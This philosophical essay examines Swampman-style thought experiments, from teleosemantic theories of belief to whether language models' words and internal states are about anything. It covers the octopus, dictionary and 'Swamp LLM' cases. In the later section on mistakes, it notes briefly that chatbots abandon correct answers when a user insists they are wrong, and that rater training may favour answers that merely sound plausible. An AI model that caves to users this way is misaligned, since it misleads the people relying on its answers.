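Papineau found the idea of design plausible in 2001, but by 2022 he thought a teleosemanticist could not assume it when arguing with people who deny it. So he has to answer Schulte with only the present causes and effects of beliefs in the everyday role.

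### Kim on possible believers

In 2021, Kim objected to the idea that a theory of belief can ignore merely possible creatures. Teleosemanticists want to explain what belief is, not just report something that accompanies it. But Kim argues that if one property explains part of the nature of another, nothing could have the second without the first. For example, if being water consists in being H2O, no sample of water could lack H2O. Similarly, if a history of selection is part of what belief is, nothing could have beliefs without one. A single possible believer with no such history would then refute the theory, even if no such creature ever exists.

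Kim holds that the intuition about Swampman therefore bears on the two ideas that give the theory its explanatory power. One is success semantics, on which the content of a belief is the condition under which actions caused by the belief succeed. The other is that biological functions come from past selection. When Swampman is thirsty, he walks to the tap and drinks, and this looks like a success just as it would for Davidson. If it is one, then success semantics applies to Swampman without any appeal to past selection, and the second idea seems unnecessary.

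This does not prove that Swampman has beliefs, and a teleosemanticist can still deny that he does. The surveys of intuitions about duplicates give little reason to treat anyone's first reaction as decisive. But Kim seems right that Papineau had to choose in 2001. If he offered a theory of what belief is, imaginary creatures would matter. If he restricted his theory to what underlies belief in the actual world, Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson could fairly call it a kind of functionalism.

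### What holds a kind together

Papineau chose the first option in 2022, but he made two large concessions. He agreed that people recognise representations by what those representations do now, and that Swampman seems, at first sight, to have some. Swampman may be unable to think about Papineau's wife or Nelson's Column, because he has never had any contact with them, but it would seem odd to deny that he can represent the wetness of the water he is standing in.

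Papineau allows that theories that leave out history seem to explain as much about present behaviour as his own does. One is success semantics on its own, which explains why someone who correctly believes that there is milk in the fridge ends up with milk, whatever her brain's history. Another keeps biological function but defines it by what helps an organism to flourish today. Papineau is happy for philosophers to work with such theories, and calls his own point about history "perhaps peripheral" to understanding representation.

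Papineau's remaining claim is that history makes representation a natural kind, by which he means a group whose members share many properties. All samples of pure water, for example, have the same density, boiling point and electrical conductivity under the same conditions. Such properties occur together far more often than they would by chance, but they don't generally cause one another, just as a horse's mane does not cause its hooves. Papineau relies on the principle that if two things regularly go together, either one causes the other or they have a common cause. He concludes that most kinds must have a single underlying property that explains why all the others go together. He calls this property super-explanatory and identifies it with the essence of the kind.

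For water, the super-explanatory property is its molecular structure, which is inside every sample. For other kinds, it is a shared history. Copies of *Moby-Dick* have the same words in the same order because printers copied them all from one original. Tigers resemble one another because they descend from the same founding population. Michael Devitt has argued that the essence of a species lies in its members' genes instead. Papineau replies that genes explain why each tiger grows stripes and claws, but common descent is still needed to explain why the same long list of genes turns up in one tiger after another.

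Representation belongs with neither books nor tigers, because it has evolved separately in many lineages. Papineau compares it to the class of animals that catch insects in the air, which includes swallows, bats and dragonflies. These animals have sharp senses, an ability to swoop, and large beaks or mouths, and they have them because similar pressures of selection acted on unrelated ancestors. He calls such groups functional kinds, following Millikan, and admits that their members have less in common than tigers do. He then lists five features that representational systems in animals tend to share:

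1. One part of the system produces an inner state, and another part responds to that state with behaviour suited to something in the outside world.
2. The system has a range of such states for a range of conditions. A frog's brain has different signals for insects in different directions and at different distances.
3. It can recognise the same thing in varied circumstances, as when a monkey spots a leopard from several angles or behind leaves.
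4. It works in stages. In primate vision, early stages detect edges and distances, and later stages use these to work out the shapes of objects.
5. Learning adjusts both what sets off a state and what the animal does in response.

An animal with any one of these features can be expected to have the others. Papineau's explanation is that natural selection has repeatedly shaped animals to fit their behaviour to their circumstances. If so, selection makes representation a kind, and to represent something is to have an inner state that selection has shaped to fit behaviour to that thing.

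This gives Papineau an answer to Schulte, who assumed that only something inside a system could explain features it displays now. Papineau says Schulte confused two questions. One is why a particular animal recognises leopards from several angles, and the answer to that lies in its brain. The other is why, across many animals, that ability so often comes with learning and with processing in stages, which a shared kind of history can explain.

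The distinction is sound, and it shows that Schulte was too quick to rule out historical properties. But it also weakens the comparison with water. Water's molecular structure explains both why a particular glassful is liquid and why all samples are alike, whereas history explains only one of the two corresponding facts about representation. A critic can reasonably object that Papineau has changed what an essence has to explain.

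It is also unclear whether selection is part of the kind or only its cause. A theorist who leaves history out can agree that selection explains why so many animals have these five features, and still say that having the features is what makes something a representational system. Papineau's own comparison suggests this too. He says that nothing can belong to the class of aerial insect-eaters unless selection has shaped it for that life. But the first bird to live on insects it caught in flight did so before selection had shaped its ancestors for it. That bird is analogous to Peters's C1, and a zoologist who saw it would surely put it in the class.

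Papineau also gave up his earlier neutrality about what "belief" refers to in other possible worlds. He now thinks talk of roles and realisers was misleading, because it suggests that "belief" names a state of the brain. A brain state can carry a belief, but believing something also involves a relation to whatever would make the belief true, and his theory is about that relation. On his new view, "belief" is the name of a kind with a certain past, and it names the same kind when people talk about imaginary worlds. Swampman, he writes, "definitely wouldn't represent". This meets Kim's demand for a theory of what belief is in every possible world. It also returns Papineau to Millikan's position, so he has to say outright that the intuition is mistaken.

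### Catcher and Misser

Four years earlier, Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) had given a different reason for keeping history in the theory. Shea gives intuitions very little weight. He is concerned with states such as those that guide a reaching hand, and sees no reason why anyone's intuitions about the content of such states should be reliable. He thinks philosophers who tested their theories against intuitions had reached an impasse, partly because their theories had shaped the intuitions. He proposes that a theory of content should show why scientists explain behaviour better when they mention representations than when they don't.

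A rifle fails this standard. Pulling the trigger moves the firing pin, which sets off the cartridge, and saying that the pin represents that someone has pulled the trigger adds nothing to this explanation. A rat in a maze, by contrast, reaches food from many starting points by many routes, and its correct representation of where it is helps explain why it gets there. When it represents its position wrongly, that explains why it gets lost.

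Correct representation explains success and misrepresentation explains failure, so Shea needs to say what counts as success. He sets two conditions. First, the system must produce an outcome robustly, meaning from various starting points and despite disturbances. Second, producing that outcome must have helped establish the behaviour in the past, through natural selection, learning from feedback, or keeping the system in existence. Deliberate design can also meet the second condition.

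To show why the second condition matters, Shea imagines two systems formed by chance. Catcher reliably reaches out and catches moving objects. Misser is equally reliable, but always reaches slightly too wide, so the object bounces off the edge of its hand. If robustness were enough, Misser would succeed whenever it failed to catch something, and an occasional catch would be an error. Suppose a random change inside Catcher makes it behave like Misser. Shea argues that nothing in its present behaviour or workings settles whether it has begun to misjudge where objects are or has acquired a new goal and started achieving it. If Catcher had already spent some time catching things and learned from doing so, the change would count as making it go wrong.

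Shea admits that this argument also rests on an intuition, so he adds another that meets his own standard. In nature, robust outcomes tend to occur together with a history that established them and inner states whose relations to the world the system exploits. The history explains why an animal produces the outcome, and the inner states explain how. When all three are present, describing the animal as having representations explains a good deal. A newly formed swamp system has only some of them. A scientist could still describe it as if it had representations, but the patterns it shares with real animals are also common elsewhere in nature, and Shea thinks pointing them out explains much less.

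He therefore thought Papineau had conceded too much even before 2022. If theories without history explained behaviour equally well, the absence of swamp creatures from the actual world would be no reason to prefer a historical theory. Shea has a similar complaint about Millikan. A swamp human who walked off a cliff would fall like anyone else, because falling doesn't depend on ancestry. Millikan doesn't explain why having content should depend on it.

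Shea's own theory makes the result about Swampman easier to accept. Evolution is only one of the histories that count, so a swamp system would begin to have contents soon after it started learning or keeping itself alive. Similarly, once R has saved C1 from a snake, R has helped to keep C1 in existence, and on Shea's view that can start to give R a function in C1's own lifetime. But the theory is plausible partly because it is limited. Shea leaves out conscious states and ordinary beliefs, and allows that a swamp human might from the first moment have contentful thoughts of the kind Davidson's story was about.

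An opponent might also define success by what is good for a system now. Misser's technique does Misser no good, so it would not count as success, and the definition would not need history. Shea replies that almost any outcome would be good for a system in some circumstances, and that we need past circumstances to pick out the relevant ones. He adds that a future benefit can't explain why a system behaves as it does today. The first reply is a version of Millikan's problem about normal conditions, and I know of no simple solution.

 

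The second will persuade only those who already think that success has to explain where a behaviour came from.

### What each side still has to show

Defenders of history now agree with their critics that present structure explains most of what a creature does, so they have to identify something it leaves unexplained. Papineau proposes the way certain features occur together across species, but he would have to show that their shared cause is part of what representation is. Shea proposes the difference between success and failure, and he would have to show in actual cases that an explanation gets worse when scientists leave out the past. Richmond later based a different use of Swampman on this kind of explanatory work.

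Critics need more than the feeling that Swampman has beliefs. Shea describes a monkey, also made by lightning, that always reaches 15 degrees to the right of any grape it sees. If the monkey's past does not matter to what it represents, a critic has to explain why it is wrong about where the grape is, rather than right about the empty space it reaches for. Saying that the monkey wants the grape won't help, because a want has content too, and the critic would have to explain what makes it a want for grapes.

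## Imagined learners used to judge language models, 2020 to 2025

Unlike Swampman, who has an ordinary brain but no past, the imaginary creatures in the debate about language models have a past, but it usually consists only of words. The best known is the octopus that Bender and Koller (2020) used in *Climbing towards NLU* to argue that a program that learns only from text cannot learn what the text means.

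### An octopus on the cable

Two English speakers on separate desert islands send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how one islander will answer the other. Then it gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts sending the replies itself.

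The octopus handles small talk well. But one day the remaining islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus has never seen a coconut or a rope, so it sends a phrase that often followed similar messages, "Cool idea, great job!" The islander may be satisfied, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Later a bear chases her, and she begs for help making a weapon from some sticks. The octopus has no idea what she means, so she would discover the deception if she survived.

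One of Bender and Koller's two claims about the octopus is that it has not learned meaning. They define meaning as a relation M, a set of pairs (e, i), in which e is an expression and i is something a speaker can use e to communicate. Understanding e means working out i. The octopus receives only the expressions, so given this definition, the claim depends little on the story.

Bender and Koller also claim that the octopus would fail at tasks that require connecting words with things. Searle assumed that the man in his Chinese Room could give perfect answers. Bender and Koller do not assume this of the octopus, because they think any system that learns only from form (the written or spoken signs themselves) would fail a sensitive enough test. Their story therefore contains a prediction that engineers could check, which is unusual for a philosophical thought experiment.

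*The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) objects that a creature that joins a conversation out of loneliness must already have some concept of communication and want to take part in it. Bender and Koller could remove the loneliness without losing much, but the objection does identify something odd about their case. Readers picture an animal that already has thoughts of its own, perhaps about crabs and currents, and never deciphers English. A language model doesn't start with thoughts of its own that English is foreign to, so the comparison may make its situation look more hopeless than it is.

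### GPT-2 and the bear

Bender and Koller tried the emergency on GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. They gave it a plea from someone who was being chased by a bear and had only sticks, and it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" They then put the plea into a short scene in which a survivalist is about to give advice, and printed the first five continuations. In one, the survivalist recommends punching the bear and running to the store. In another, he says to place the sticks over your head, and that your heart will then stop and you will feel no fear.

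Bender and Koller also had GPT-2 complete the words "Three plus five equals". In five attempts it gave seven, six, ten and five, and once no number. They thought that no pure language model could do this sum.

They were wrong about that. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, report that leading models match or exceed people on benchmarks in advanced mathematics, programming and graduate-level science, and reliably pass short, controlled Turing tests. They add that a model may learn to solve mathematical problems from predicting text alone. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that current models often give plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult.

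A defender of the octopus argument can reply that today's chatbots have learned from more than form. After pre-training, companies tune them on instructions and human ratings, and many models also learn from images. Bender and Koller had explicitly excluded systems whose training data go beyond form, and they accepted that even a collection of computer code might contain helpful extras, such as tests that pair inputs with correct outputs. The reply is fair, but it means the argument no longer applies to most of the chatbots people use.

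Two of Bender and Koller's other tests are stricter. In one, a model that has seen only Java code, without any inputs or outputs, has to run a program. In the other, a model learns from English text and a separate set of unlabelled photographs, and then has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller called both tests ridiculous, arguing that the training data lack what the tasks require. Today's models that answer questions about photographs do not refute this, because they have generally learned from pictures paired with text. But Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, reviews evidence that language models and vision models arrange their representations in similar ways, and that researchers can sometimes match the two arrangements with few or no labelled pairs. Matching the word "dog" to a cluster of dog pictures does not show that a model could count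 the jumping dogs, but it makes the photograph test look less hopeless than it did in 2020.

Some translation programs learn from separate texts in two languages, with nothing to indicate which sentences correspond. Bender and Koller wrote that if these programs became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they also suggested that accurate translation might not require understanding after all. Someone could say the same about arithmetic or advice on bears, and then no success would count against their first claim, that the octopus lacks meaning. That would make it a claim about what the word "meaning" should cover, and the octopus's failures would no longer support it.

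The failed prediction weakens the intuition that the octopus does not understand English, but does not show that the intuition is wrong. Blockhead would also give good advice about bears if its programmers had thought of the question. The octopus seems not to understand partly because it is helpless when the bear appears, and people normally detect a lack of understanding in one another from such helplessness. Coelho Mollo and Millière retell the story so that the islanders might never notice the switch. Their octopus is in much the same position as the man in the Chinese Room, and a reader who still denies that its messages mean anything can no longer point to its mistakes. The people who found the original story convincing also misjudged what such a learner could do, which is a reason to be wary of their other reactions to the story.

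Bender and Koller also cited evidence about real learners. Dutch-speaking children who watched German television did not learn German, and infants picked up Mandarin sound distinctions from a person in the room but not from television or radio. Television supplies pictures along with speech, so these findings suggest that children need someone to interact with. They are weak evidence about a program that evidently learns grammar in a way no child does.

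### A dictionary and a recording of the senses

The octopus thought experiment resembles an earlier one from "The Symbol Grounding Problem" (1990), in which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. As Coelho Mollo and Millière describe the case, the learner knows no language at all. Looking up one string of characters leads only to other strings, so the learner never links any of them to an actual horse or tree. Harnad concluded that some symbols must connect with what a system senses.

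Unlike the bear example, this case makes no prediction that better technology could prove wrong. But it is a poor model of what language models learn from. A dictionary defines words but does not record what people did with them, whereas training text includes recipes, quarrels, news reports and the moves of millions of games. Few people who had heard only about the dictionary would expect a learner to recover the state of an Othello board from lists of moves, but Othello-GPT did. Harnad could reply that a state that mirrors a board still needs something to make it *about* the board. That is a good reply, but he would have to give up the impression that a learner with only symbols can do no more than move from one symbol to another.

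In the 2023 version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière described a case designed to prompt the opposite intuition to the octopus case. They imagined a device, the Sensorigraph, that records human sensation and movement, and a model, the S-model, that learns from the recordings. The S-model has never seen or touched anything. Like a language model, it receives only numbers produced by people's interactions with the world. But readers who think that the octopus is cut off from coconuts may well be less sure about a machine that has learned from thousands of recordings of people picking them up. If so, they cannot object to the octopus simply because it learned secondhand.

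The 2025 revision omits the S-model, but one of its arguments gives a reason not to trust the more generous reaction either. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that linking words to sensory representations does not solve Harnad's problem, because something still has to connect those representations to the world. They consider CLIP, a real model that learns to match pictures with captions, a poor candidate for having states that are about things. People may judge the S-model more generously only because sight and touch seem closer to objects than words do.

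### Luke's text message

The octopus and dictionary cases both lead readers to ask what the learner has had contact with. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, think this is the wrong question. In their main case, ants crawling through the sand at a picnic happen to form the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". At the same moment, Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends a text message with the same words. The ants, like Putnam's, have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about Peano, since it was Gödel who proved this.

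Now suppose that Luke had never heard of Peano until he read a one-sentence article containing the same mistake. He has no other information about Peano, and what he does believe fits Gödel better. He doesn't even need to be right about what people called Peano at the time. Both men might have gone by "Georg Kreisel" during their lives and received their present names later. Luke's message would still be about Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen combine this case with Twin Earth and with Putnam's elms and beeches, and argue roughly as follows:

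1. Luke's word "Peano" refers to Peano, although Luke has no experience of him and could not tell him from Gödel.
2. It does so because Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.
3. A language model learns from text in which the name has the same history.
4. So if the model also belongs to that community, its word "Peano" refers to Peano, and its lack of contact with the world is no objection.

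They say that models look much more like Luke than like ants, since models converse in ordinary ways, and that the usual reasons for excluding models from the community are unconvincing. They do not claim to have proved that models belong to it.

This is compatible with much of what Bender and Koller say about the octopus. Mandelkern and Linzen observe that Bender and Koller mainly asked whether a model can learn how words relate to things, whereas their own question is whether the model's words are related to things in that way. The octopus's word "coconut" could refer to coconuts even though the octopus could not find one in a pile of fruit, just as Putnam could talk about beeches without being able to recognise one.

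The first step relies on an intuition much like Kripke's about Gödel and Schmidt, which divided people in surveys. People may agree more about Luke, whose situation is much more ordinary, but that is a guess. The second step is a more serious problem. If a word's history were enough, a parrot that repeats a sentence would be saying something, and *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (Grindrod 2024) begins from the usual view that it is not. The argument must therefore depend mostly on membership of the community, and Luke's case does not show what membership requires, because he is a student who already speaks English and knows what a name is. The octopus would have been a harder test, because it is unclear whether an eavesdropper who takes over a conversation has joined the community or is only imitating it.

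Mandelkern and Linzen's conclusion also concerns words, not internal states. A printed page can refer to Paris without having any internal representation of it. The word "Paris" in a model's output might similarly refer to the city even if the map-like state that Gurnee and Tegmark found tracks only the statistics of place names. Grindrod thinks this separation is an advantage. On his view, a model's outputs can be meaningful because they depend on an existing language, whether or not anything inside the model has content.

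### Sita and the bat

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) reject that separation. They argue that words have meaning on a given occasion only if they are produced with the right kinds of intention, and that language models have no such intentions.

They support the first premise with a series of imagined speakers, most of them called Sita. In one case Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", thinking that she has seen the animal. Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat and takes her to mean that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false, so her intention must have fixed the meaning even though another reading was more natural. In another case she says that Malik, a five-year-old who is 130 centimetres tall, is quite tall. This is true if she means tall for his age. (They give ChatGPT as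 the source for the average height of five-year-olds. This is less inconsistent than it sounds, since they also hold that people can gain knowledge from meaningless outputs.)

An argument about conventions extends the conclusion from these cases to all outputs. Marks and sounds mean nothing by themselves, and different communities use the same ones differently. In Canada a boot is something to wear, while in Britain it can also be the trunk of a car. When Sita says that there is something in the boot, her intentions determine which convention she is following. If nothing determines this for a language model, no convention applies to its output. Hattiangadi and Schoubye require only that the right concept explain why Sita speaks as she does, and speakers need not think about conventions.

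These cases are far more ordinary than the octopus, and people have a lot of practice at working out what others mean, so the judgements are probably reliable. But every speaker in these cases has intentions. The cases show that a speaker's intention can override the most natural reading, but not that the natural reading disappears when there is no such intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also include a case that points the other way. Sita overhears someone say that a bat is stuck in the window and repeats it without knowing which kind of bat they meant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that her report takes its content from the earlier speaker, but they think such reports are rare. For a language model, which gets all its words from other people, this kind of borrowing could be normal. It would be messier than Sita's, because the earlier speakers did not all mean the same thing by "bat".

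Hattiangadi and Schoubye's second premise is a set of claims about how language models work, and it does not depend on imagined cases. Some of these claims are weak. They say that a model encodes "bat" with the same vector (a list of numbers) whether the word means the animal or the club, so nothing inside the model could play the role of Sita's concept. This is true only of the model's starting vector. Grindrod explains that older systems gave each word a single fixed vector, but the networks behind current models replace the starting vector with one that depends on the surrounding text. A model can therefore have different internal states for the two meanings of "bat". Deciding whether either state counts as a concept requires a theory of content.

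They also argue that because a model is trained to predict tokens (the small pieces into which a program divides text), any intentions it has must be intentions to predict tokens. The same reasoning would imply that people only ever reproduce, because evolution selected for reproduction. Millière and Buckner call this kind of inference the redescription fallacy, because it mistakes the task that shaped a system for a full account of what the system does.

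The dispute with Mandelkern and Linzen is over how much intention borrowing a name requires. Kripke wrote that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not referring to the emperor, because a borrower has to intend to use the name as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any such intention must be little more than a general intention to take part in a shared language, and they see no clear argument that models could not have it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that a general intention cannot determine which of two kinds of bat is meant. According to Millière and Buckner's survey, others do not require intentions. Koch argues that a model's design, which makes it continue past usage, can play the same role as an intention, and Pepp argues that a name can pass from one user to the next by mechanical repetition.

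The same survey describes a difficulty that Lederman and Mahowald found in the behaviour of real models. Models can apparently name new things, such as the parts of a picture they have just made out of typed characters. Such a name has no history in the training text for the model to inherit. This behaviour does not have to be imagined, but whether the name refers to anything still depends on a theory of reference.

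### What the reader is asked to picture

The cases invite different verdicts partly because each one draws attention to some features of a learner or speaker and leaves others out.

| Case | What the reader pictures | What is left out | Verdict it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | Someone looking up one unknown symbol after another | Reports, stories and conversations | The symbols mean nothing to the learner |
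| Octopus | A clever animal listening to two strangers | What its pattern-finding builds inside it | Its messages have no meaning of their own |
| S-model | A machine that learns from human sight, touch and movement | What its training rewards | It may have some connection with the world |
| Luke | A student who has read one false sentence | What makes him a member of the community | His word refers |
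| Sita | A speaker with a particular thing in mind | Speakers without intentions | Her intention fixes the meaning |

The octopus hears only two people, whereas language models are often trained on trillions of words. Bender and Koller say the amount makes no difference, because more form is still only form. They may be right about meaning, but the amount does affect performance, since an octopus that had intercepted that much text would have seen a lot of advice about bears. The amount also affects what kind of process a reader should imagine. Bender and Koller thought that an octopus without meaning would have to memorise endless pairs of messages and replies, much as Blockhead does. Søgaard points out that language models can memorise only a small fraction of their training data, so they need some other way to predict the rest.

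The story also includes almost nothing about what goes on inside the octopus. If the octopus had worked out a map of the two islands from the messages, with the coconut palms in the right places, and consulted it whenever it replied, many readers would probably be less sure that its messages meant nothing. This detail would not settle what the map is about, but the studies of Llama-2 and Othello-GPT make such a map realistic. Anyone who judges the octopus without considering this possibility is relying on an unstated guess about how it produces its replies.

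The origin of the text is easier to overlook, because the dictionary and the octopus story both include it but draw no conclusion from it. The islanders sent their messages about coconuts because they were looking at real ones. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that such dealings with the world leave traces in the form of language. For example, people tend to report events in the order they happened, as Caesar did in "Veni, vidi, vici". Mandelkern and Linzen rely even more heavily on the origin of words. Suppose the octopus had learned from random electrical noise that happened to match the islanders' messages exactly. It would be identical inside to the original octopus, as Swampman is to Davidson, but Mandelkern and Linzen would presumably deny that its word "coconut" referred to anything. Bender and Koller would treat the two octopuses alike, since they hold that the original did not learn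 meaning from the real messages either.

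## A language model with the right weights and no training, 2025 to 2026

In the 2025 revision of their paper on grounding, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagined a language model that, unlike the octopus that learned from electrical noise, has learned nothing. Its weights, the numbers that training normally adjusts, are drawn at random and happen to match those of a trained chatbot exactly, so it would give the same answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière concluded that its internal states would still not be about anything. They based this on a theory of what makes the states of real models about things.

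### Information and a history of selection

The theory concerns referential grounding, a connection between an internal state and a thing in the world that does not depend on anyone's interpretation. It has two conditions, both from teleosemantics, which Coelho Mollo and Millière kept in the final version of the paper, published in February 2026:

1. The state carries information about the thing because causes link the two, as they link smoke to fire. The system must also use the state for the information it carries.
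2. Past selection kept the state because it carried that information. Carrying it is then the state's function, and the state misrepresents when it fails to do so.

Language models plausibly meet the first condition at second hand. Few people have been near enriched uranium, but the rest can talk about it because others have passed on what they know. Coelho Mollo and Millière see a language model as another link in this chain of communication. Williams is less sure, because people often write about things that are absent, past or fictional, which makes the word "coconut" a less reliable sign of a coconut than smoke is of fire.

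The second condition is harder to meet because pre-training rewards a model only for predicting text. But a system can do one thing by doing another, as a heart moves blood by contracting. Coelho Mollo and Millière call prediction the model's proximate function and ask whether training also gives it ultimate functions that involve the world.

The main argument appeals to post-training. In a simplified example, judges read pairs of answers and prefer whichever contains more truth. An algorithm then makes the preferred answers more likely and the others less likely, while keeping the model close to its earlier behaviour. Some internal states help the model give true answers because they carry information about the world, and the algorithm strengthens or preserves them for that reason. A state that tracks which city is the capital of Poland would acquire the function of tracking it. It can have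 this function even if the model is not very reliable, just as a diseased heart still has the function of pumping.

In practice, judges reward the answers they believe. If most of them think that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the training favours "Sydney". Cojocariu (2026) makes a related complaint in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, that a frog goes hungry when its fly detector misfires, whereas a language model is connected to the world only through human raters. An indirect connection can be enough. A dog learns to find explosives because a handler rewards it, and it seems fair to say that its alert is about explosives. But the handler knows where the explosives are, having hidden them. The argument from post-training is therefore strongest where judges check the answers. Where they go by how an answer sounds, the model's states may only have the function of tracking what people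 find plausible.

Coelho Mollo and Millière are more tentative about pre-training, where they argue from efficiency. If a body of text describes 1,000 situations in 100 ways each, a model could memorise all 100,000 descriptions, or it could track which situation the text is about and learn the 100 ways of describing things once. The second method takes only about 1,100 items and also works for sentences the model has never seen. Predicting text well is mathematically equivalent to compressing it well, so training should favour states that track the situations behind the text. Their best evidence comes from board-game models such as Othello-GPT, and they claim only that such states develop in limited domains.

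There is some further evidence that compression favours a good model of the world, though it does not guarantee one. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment in which Shai and colleagues trained models on sequences from a process with hidden states. The models' activations came to encode how probable each hidden state was, given the sequence so far. But Goldstein and Levinstein also report a finding by Vafa and colleagues that models can pass the usual tests even when their internal picture of a domain is not very coherent.

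Pre-training reinforces the likely next word, so Williams's view implies a linguistic standard of success even for states that pre-training produces and that track the situation behind a text.

### Two models with the same weights

Coelho Mollo and Millière call their version of Swampman "Swamp LLM". A model M1 goes through pre-training and post-training in the usual way. Another model, M2, has never received any training data, but its random starting weights happen to equal M1's final weights. They hold that M1 can have states that are about the world and that M2 has none, for two reasons:

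- M2 has no causal history, so at the moment of its creation no causal link connects its states with the world, and they carry no information about it.
- Nothing selected M2's states, so they have no functions, and there is no objective basis for calling some of its outputs correct and others incorrect.

This would not last if someone then fine-tuned M2, since even a little training would begin to give its states functions.

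An anonymous referee suggested the other case, Lucky Pre-Training. Here M2 does learn to predict text, and by coincidence pre-training alone gives it the weights that M1 has after both pre-training and post-training. If the argument from pre-training works, some of M2's states can be about the world, because learning to predict text was enough to give them that content. The states that got their content from post-training in M1 lack that content in M2, even though the two models have the same weights.

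Coelho Mollo and Millière compare Swamp LLM with ants that happen to trace words in the sand and chimpanzees that happen to type a Shakespeare play. The comparison makes their verdict look easier to reach than it is. A trail in the sand does nothing once the ants have gone, whereas M2 could answer questions about the play, summarise its third act and point out a misprint. Perhaps M2's output would be meaningless too, but someone could be sure that the ants' words are meaningless without being sure that M2's output is.

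### Does the duplicate carry information?

By the usual statistical measure, M2's states carry as much information about the world as M1's. Suppose a two-valued state indicates whether the city in a prompt is north or south of the equator. Half the test cities are in each hemisphere, and the state matches the facts for 90% of the cities in each. Knowing the state reduces the uncertainty about the hemisphere from 1 bit to −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, so the state carries about 0.53 bits of information. The same prompts produce the same states in M2, so the figure for M2 is also 0.53. The probe that Gurnee and Tegmark fitted to Llama-2 would likewise work just as well on a swamp Llama-2.

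Other definitions also give the same result for both models. Goldstein and Levinstein explain that, for Fred Dretske, a state carries the information that something is true only if, under suitable background conditions, the state makes it certain. A 90% match fails that test in both models. Other philosophers require only that the state make the fact more probable, and in both models it raises the probability from 50% to 90%.

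The claim that M2 lacks information must therefore be about how the match came about. If Nairobi had been in the northern hemisphere, people would have written different things about it and M1 would probably have had different weights, but M2's weights would have been the same. This difference is real, and Coelho Mollo and Millière define the relevant kind of information in terms of a correlation with underlying causes.

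Such a difference can matter to what something represents. Goldstein and Levinstein note that causal theories can explain why a photograph of one identical twin is a picture of that twin, although it resembles both equally. A similar case is possible with language models. If people on Twin Earth wrote exactly the same texts as people on Earth, and a company there trained a model in exactly the same way, the two models would have identical weights. If the Earth model had a state about water, the matching state in the other model would presumably be about XYZ. Swamp LLM's matching state has no connection with either liquid. A critic could say that it is about whatever the two liquids have in common, such as being clear and drinkable, but would then have to give up the idea that M2 represents exactly what M1 does.

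But this argument applies mainly to what a model has stored in its weights. Suppose someone is playing chess and types each move into M2. The position on her board affects what she types, which affects the model's states. M1 would have the same kind of link to the game. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit their claim to the moment of M2's creation, before anyone has used it. Once someone uses it, a lack of causal links can't explain why M2 fails to represent the position of her queen. That has to depend on whether its states have functions.

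### What would count as a mistake?

Suppose M1 and M2 perform identical computations and both answer that the capital of Australia is Sydney. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory, M1 has misrepresented Australia, while M2 has only produced characters that a reader would be wrong to believe.

Their reason is similar to Shea's point about Catcher and Misser, that present behaviour does not settle what a system is supposed to do. M2's behaviour fits both the task of answering truly and the task of continuing a text as people would. Correcting M2 would not show which task it has. If it changed its answer to Canberra, that would suggest that truth is the standard, but chatbots also abandon correct answers when a user insists that they are wrong. M1's history gives some help, because its judges were supposed to favour accurate answers, but it may not fully settle the matter, since judges also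 like friendly, confident answers.

The theory has a problem with prompts that contain examples. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model can acquire functions while it processes such a prompt, with no change to its weights. In one experiment they mention, the prompt pairs colour words such as "cyan" with numbers that specify the colour, and the model has to continue the pattern. The right answer depends on what the colours are like. They suggest that the model in effect optimises for this task as it runs, which selects the patterns of activity that suit the task. M2 would do the same. If this process counts as selection, some of M2's states could come to represent colours on its first such prompt, without any fine-tuning. If it doesn't, it can't make M1's states represent colours either.

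M2 is also likely to undergo selection soon. An engineer who runs it and finds that it answers well will save the file, and M2 will then still exist because of its good answers. On Shea's view, which Williams follows, M2 might therefore start to acquire functions as soon as someone keeps it for being useful.

The engineer could even do this systematically, drawing one set of random weights after another and deleting every set that performs badly. This would be selection among random variants, as in evolution. Ordinary training differs because each adjustment is meant to improve the model's predictions, but Goldstein and Levinstein think this difference does not matter to teleosemantics. Suppose the engineer eventually draws M1's weights and keeps them. They came from the same kind of random draw as M2's, yet on a historical theory they can have functions because the engineer kept them for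 a reason. This is no stranger than what the theory implies about new mutations, but it means that what a state is about can depend on why the engineer kept the weights.

### An unlikely draw and an ordinary copy

In reality, the engineer would never succeed. A fairly small language model has 7 billion weights, often stored in 16 bits each, for a total of 112 billion bits. If every pattern of bits is equally likely, the chance of drawing one particular set of weights is 1 in 2 to the power 112 billion, or about 1 in 10 to the power 34 billion.

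The exact figure depends on how one draws the weights. Engineers usually start training from small random numbers rather than random bits. Many different sets of weights would also behave identically, because shuffling the units within a layer doesn't change what the model computes. For a model with 32 layers of 11,000 such units, however, this reduces the exponent of 34 billion by only about a million.

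People's reactions to this case may be unreliable because it is so remote from experience. Every untrained model anyone has run has produced gibberish. A reader who feels that a random model's output must be meaningless may be relying on that experience, which is no guide to a case where the output is excellent. Neander explained people's readiness to find functions in accidental creatures in much the same way. If her explanation weakens the intuition that Swampman has thoughts, this one equally weakens any intuition that Swamp LLM has no thoughts.

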